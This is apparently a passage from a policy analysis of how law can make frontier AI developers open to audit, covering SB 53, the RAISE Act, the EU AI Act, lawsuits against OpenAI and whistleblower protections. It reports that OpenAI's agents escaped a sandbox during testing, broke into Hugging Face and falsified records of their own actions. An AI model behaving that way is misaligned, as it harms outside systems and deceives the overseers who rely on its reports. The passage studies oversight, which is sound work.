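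Whether California's SB 53 applies to a company can depend on how much computing it used, which companies rarely disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. When the state's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

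The published frameworks give critics something definite to test. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group thought OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that have high hacking ability and can also work alone for long periods. It believed this model lacked the second ability. OpenAI's compliance therefore depended on a claim that a model lacked a capability, which is the kind of claim auditors find hardest to confirm.

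### Why the Hugging Face break-in triggered no report

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
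- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could have made it reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Goyal and colleagues read it similarly. But the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A critic could therefore argue that agents that falsified records of their own actions deceived OpenAI outside any test of deception, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased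 catastrophic risk.

According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". State officials could not yet have read the best evidence on this point, the finding about falsified records that Wijk and colleagues published about two weeks later. The developer decides first whether an event qualifies, and if it decides not, the state may never hear of the event. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

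KQED also warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to report. Meta, one of the companies it named, disclosed a similar breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by outsiders, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for a stronger SB 53.

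### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks, will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents (California allows 15 days), and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline will apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident.

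Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the audits are mandatory, a developer can't quietly drop out after an unfavorable draft, as the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could. The audits will reach a withheld system only if auditors can look beyond the models the company lists, for example by checking its computing records.

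In the European Union, developers disclose directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted in comparing the AI Act with California's SB 53. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model before putting it on the market. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Anything they publish can be a summary that omits commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

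The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer that refuses, far more than any American state can do under the laws above. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only by its own staff. The Act also recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

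Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house avoids California's transparency report and may avoid the European one, which gives it another reason not to release it.

### A federal review with unpublished terms

The US government reviews frontier models before release under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, officials finished the framework that governs it on 1 August but did not publish it. They previewed it for selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

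On 9 September more than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the administration's AI testing framework. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the review (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

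The best argument for secrecy, made by The Next Web, is that a published framework would show adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide who conducts the review, how long it takes or what happens to a model that fails. Without those facts, outsiders who hear that a model passed can't tell whether the review could have found anything wrong, and they can't argue that the government set the wrong standard. A developer that never plans to release a model would also have no reason to submit it for pre-release review.

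At the end of September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed an accord at a meeting with Trump. They promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is not binding, so outsiders still depend on the companies' consent.

### How discovery works

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can force the other to hand over evidence before the trial. This stage is called discovery, and it suits an auditor's problem surprisingly well. Suppose that someone sues a developer in California and suspects that it has a secret model. The plaintiff's lawyers could use several tools:

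- **Demands for documents.** The lawyers can ask for a category, such as records of every model above 10^26 operations that staff used between May and September. They don't need to know the model's name.
- **Requests for admission.** The lawyers write a statement, such as "You had a model in July that outperformed every model you had released." The developer must admit it, deny it, or say after a reasonable inquiry that it doesn't know enough to answer. If the developer ignores the request, the court can treat the statement as true.
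- **Depositions.** Lawyers question employees under oath, with a transcript. They can also name a topic and require the company to send the person who knows most about it.

A developer in a lawsuit can object that a question is irrelevant or would reveal a trade secret, but a judge then decides whether it has to answer. It can't simply refuse to confirm or deny, as the CIA did. A company that disobeys the judge risks fines, an order treating the disputed fact as proven, or losing the case. When a developer refuses to answer a trusted reviewer, by contrast, readers of the report have to draw their own conclusions.

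The evidence also goes to the plaintiff's lawyers, whose job is to use it against the developer. Unlike most trusted reviewers, they don't have to stay on good terms with the company, and they can hire experts to look for what its staff missed.

Discovery has limits. Plaintiffs need a valid legal claim and can demand only material that bears on it. Companies can withhold communications with their lawyers. For trade secrets, judges usually issue a protective order, which may let only the other side's lawyers and experts read the documents. If the parties settle, the public may never see them. Trials are more open. In May 2026 a coalition critical of OpenAI said that the trial of Elon Musk's suit against the company was revealing new evidence about its governance, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). However, that evidence concerned OpenAI's charitable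 mission, and a trial over corporate structure gives little reason to ask about unreleased models.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

State officials can demand evidence before they sue. The California Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of September, in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of thwarting that investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

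California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both counts use the same definition, outsiders knew about no more than a third of the incidents. The definitions may differ, because a company answering a subpoena might include minor episodes that it would leave out of a blog post. Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "one of 80 known incidents", but that figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

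California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about how safely it tests its models. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the conduct. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

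Four days earlier, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and two other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. The non-profits also allege nuisance and unfair competition, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing new models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California lets private plaintiffs sue for unfair competition only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say the threat from AI has made them divert resources from their other work, a kind of loss that the state's highest court has accepted before. If the suit survives, it could open all five developers to discovery. The companies will probably argue that only legislators can halt an industry, and a judge who agreed could dismiss the suit before it produced much evidence.

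Both cases are at the earliest stage. No court had ruled on any of California's claims the day after it filed, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under the state's rules, plaintiffs must normally wait ten days after serving a defendant before demanding documents, and the defendant then has 30 days to respond. California could therefore expect OpenAI's first formal answers in late December at the earliest, and disputes over trade secrets could delay the documents for months.

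Other states are trying to make sure the evidence survives that long. Iowa and 15 other states have ordered OpenAI to preserve records of its safety policies, tests and pre-release models, and warned that it could face sanctions if it doesn't, according to Forkast. OpenAI has said it deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the break-in, so an opponent's experts might one day ask a judge to let them query it.

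Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. This would be something like a permanent audit, and an overseer appointed by the judge could stay without OpenAI's permission. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

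### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees know about the systems that outsiders are trying to find. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. On 1 September The Information had reported that the company's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of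 Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

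The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened the message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research and has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

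Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the deleted messages might have supported either side. The company may have had a real leak to investigate, and may also have treated ordinary contact with evaluators as suspicious.

Whatever the motive, the firings can make audits harder. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. METR's check on Anthropic's written answers depended on employees volunteering for private interviews, and few will volunteer if they think they could be fired for it. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

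### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including violations of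 SB 53.

The Institute for Law & AI welcomes these protections but finds large gaps in them:

- **People.** Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Outside evaluators have none either.
- **Dangers.** The same threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage applies, and a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large it is.
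- **Consequences.** The labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue for damages.
- **Response.** The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

The act's list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists, the public and auditors such as METR. On the researchers' own account, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect what they told METR or Greenblatt. Balesni might have a stronger claim for the concerns he raised with a board member and a senior executive. But he would have to show that he reasonably believed the new model designs posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is hard to prove about a design that might make future models harder to monitor.

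Federal trade-secret law also exempts employees from liability under that law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Suppose an engineer knows that her company runs a powerful model it has never mentioned. If she has good reason to believe that the company misled the public about the model's dangers, she can report that to the attorney general. If she knows only that the model exists, she probably has no violation to report, because a company may legally keep a model secret, and she could lose her job for telling an auditor about it.
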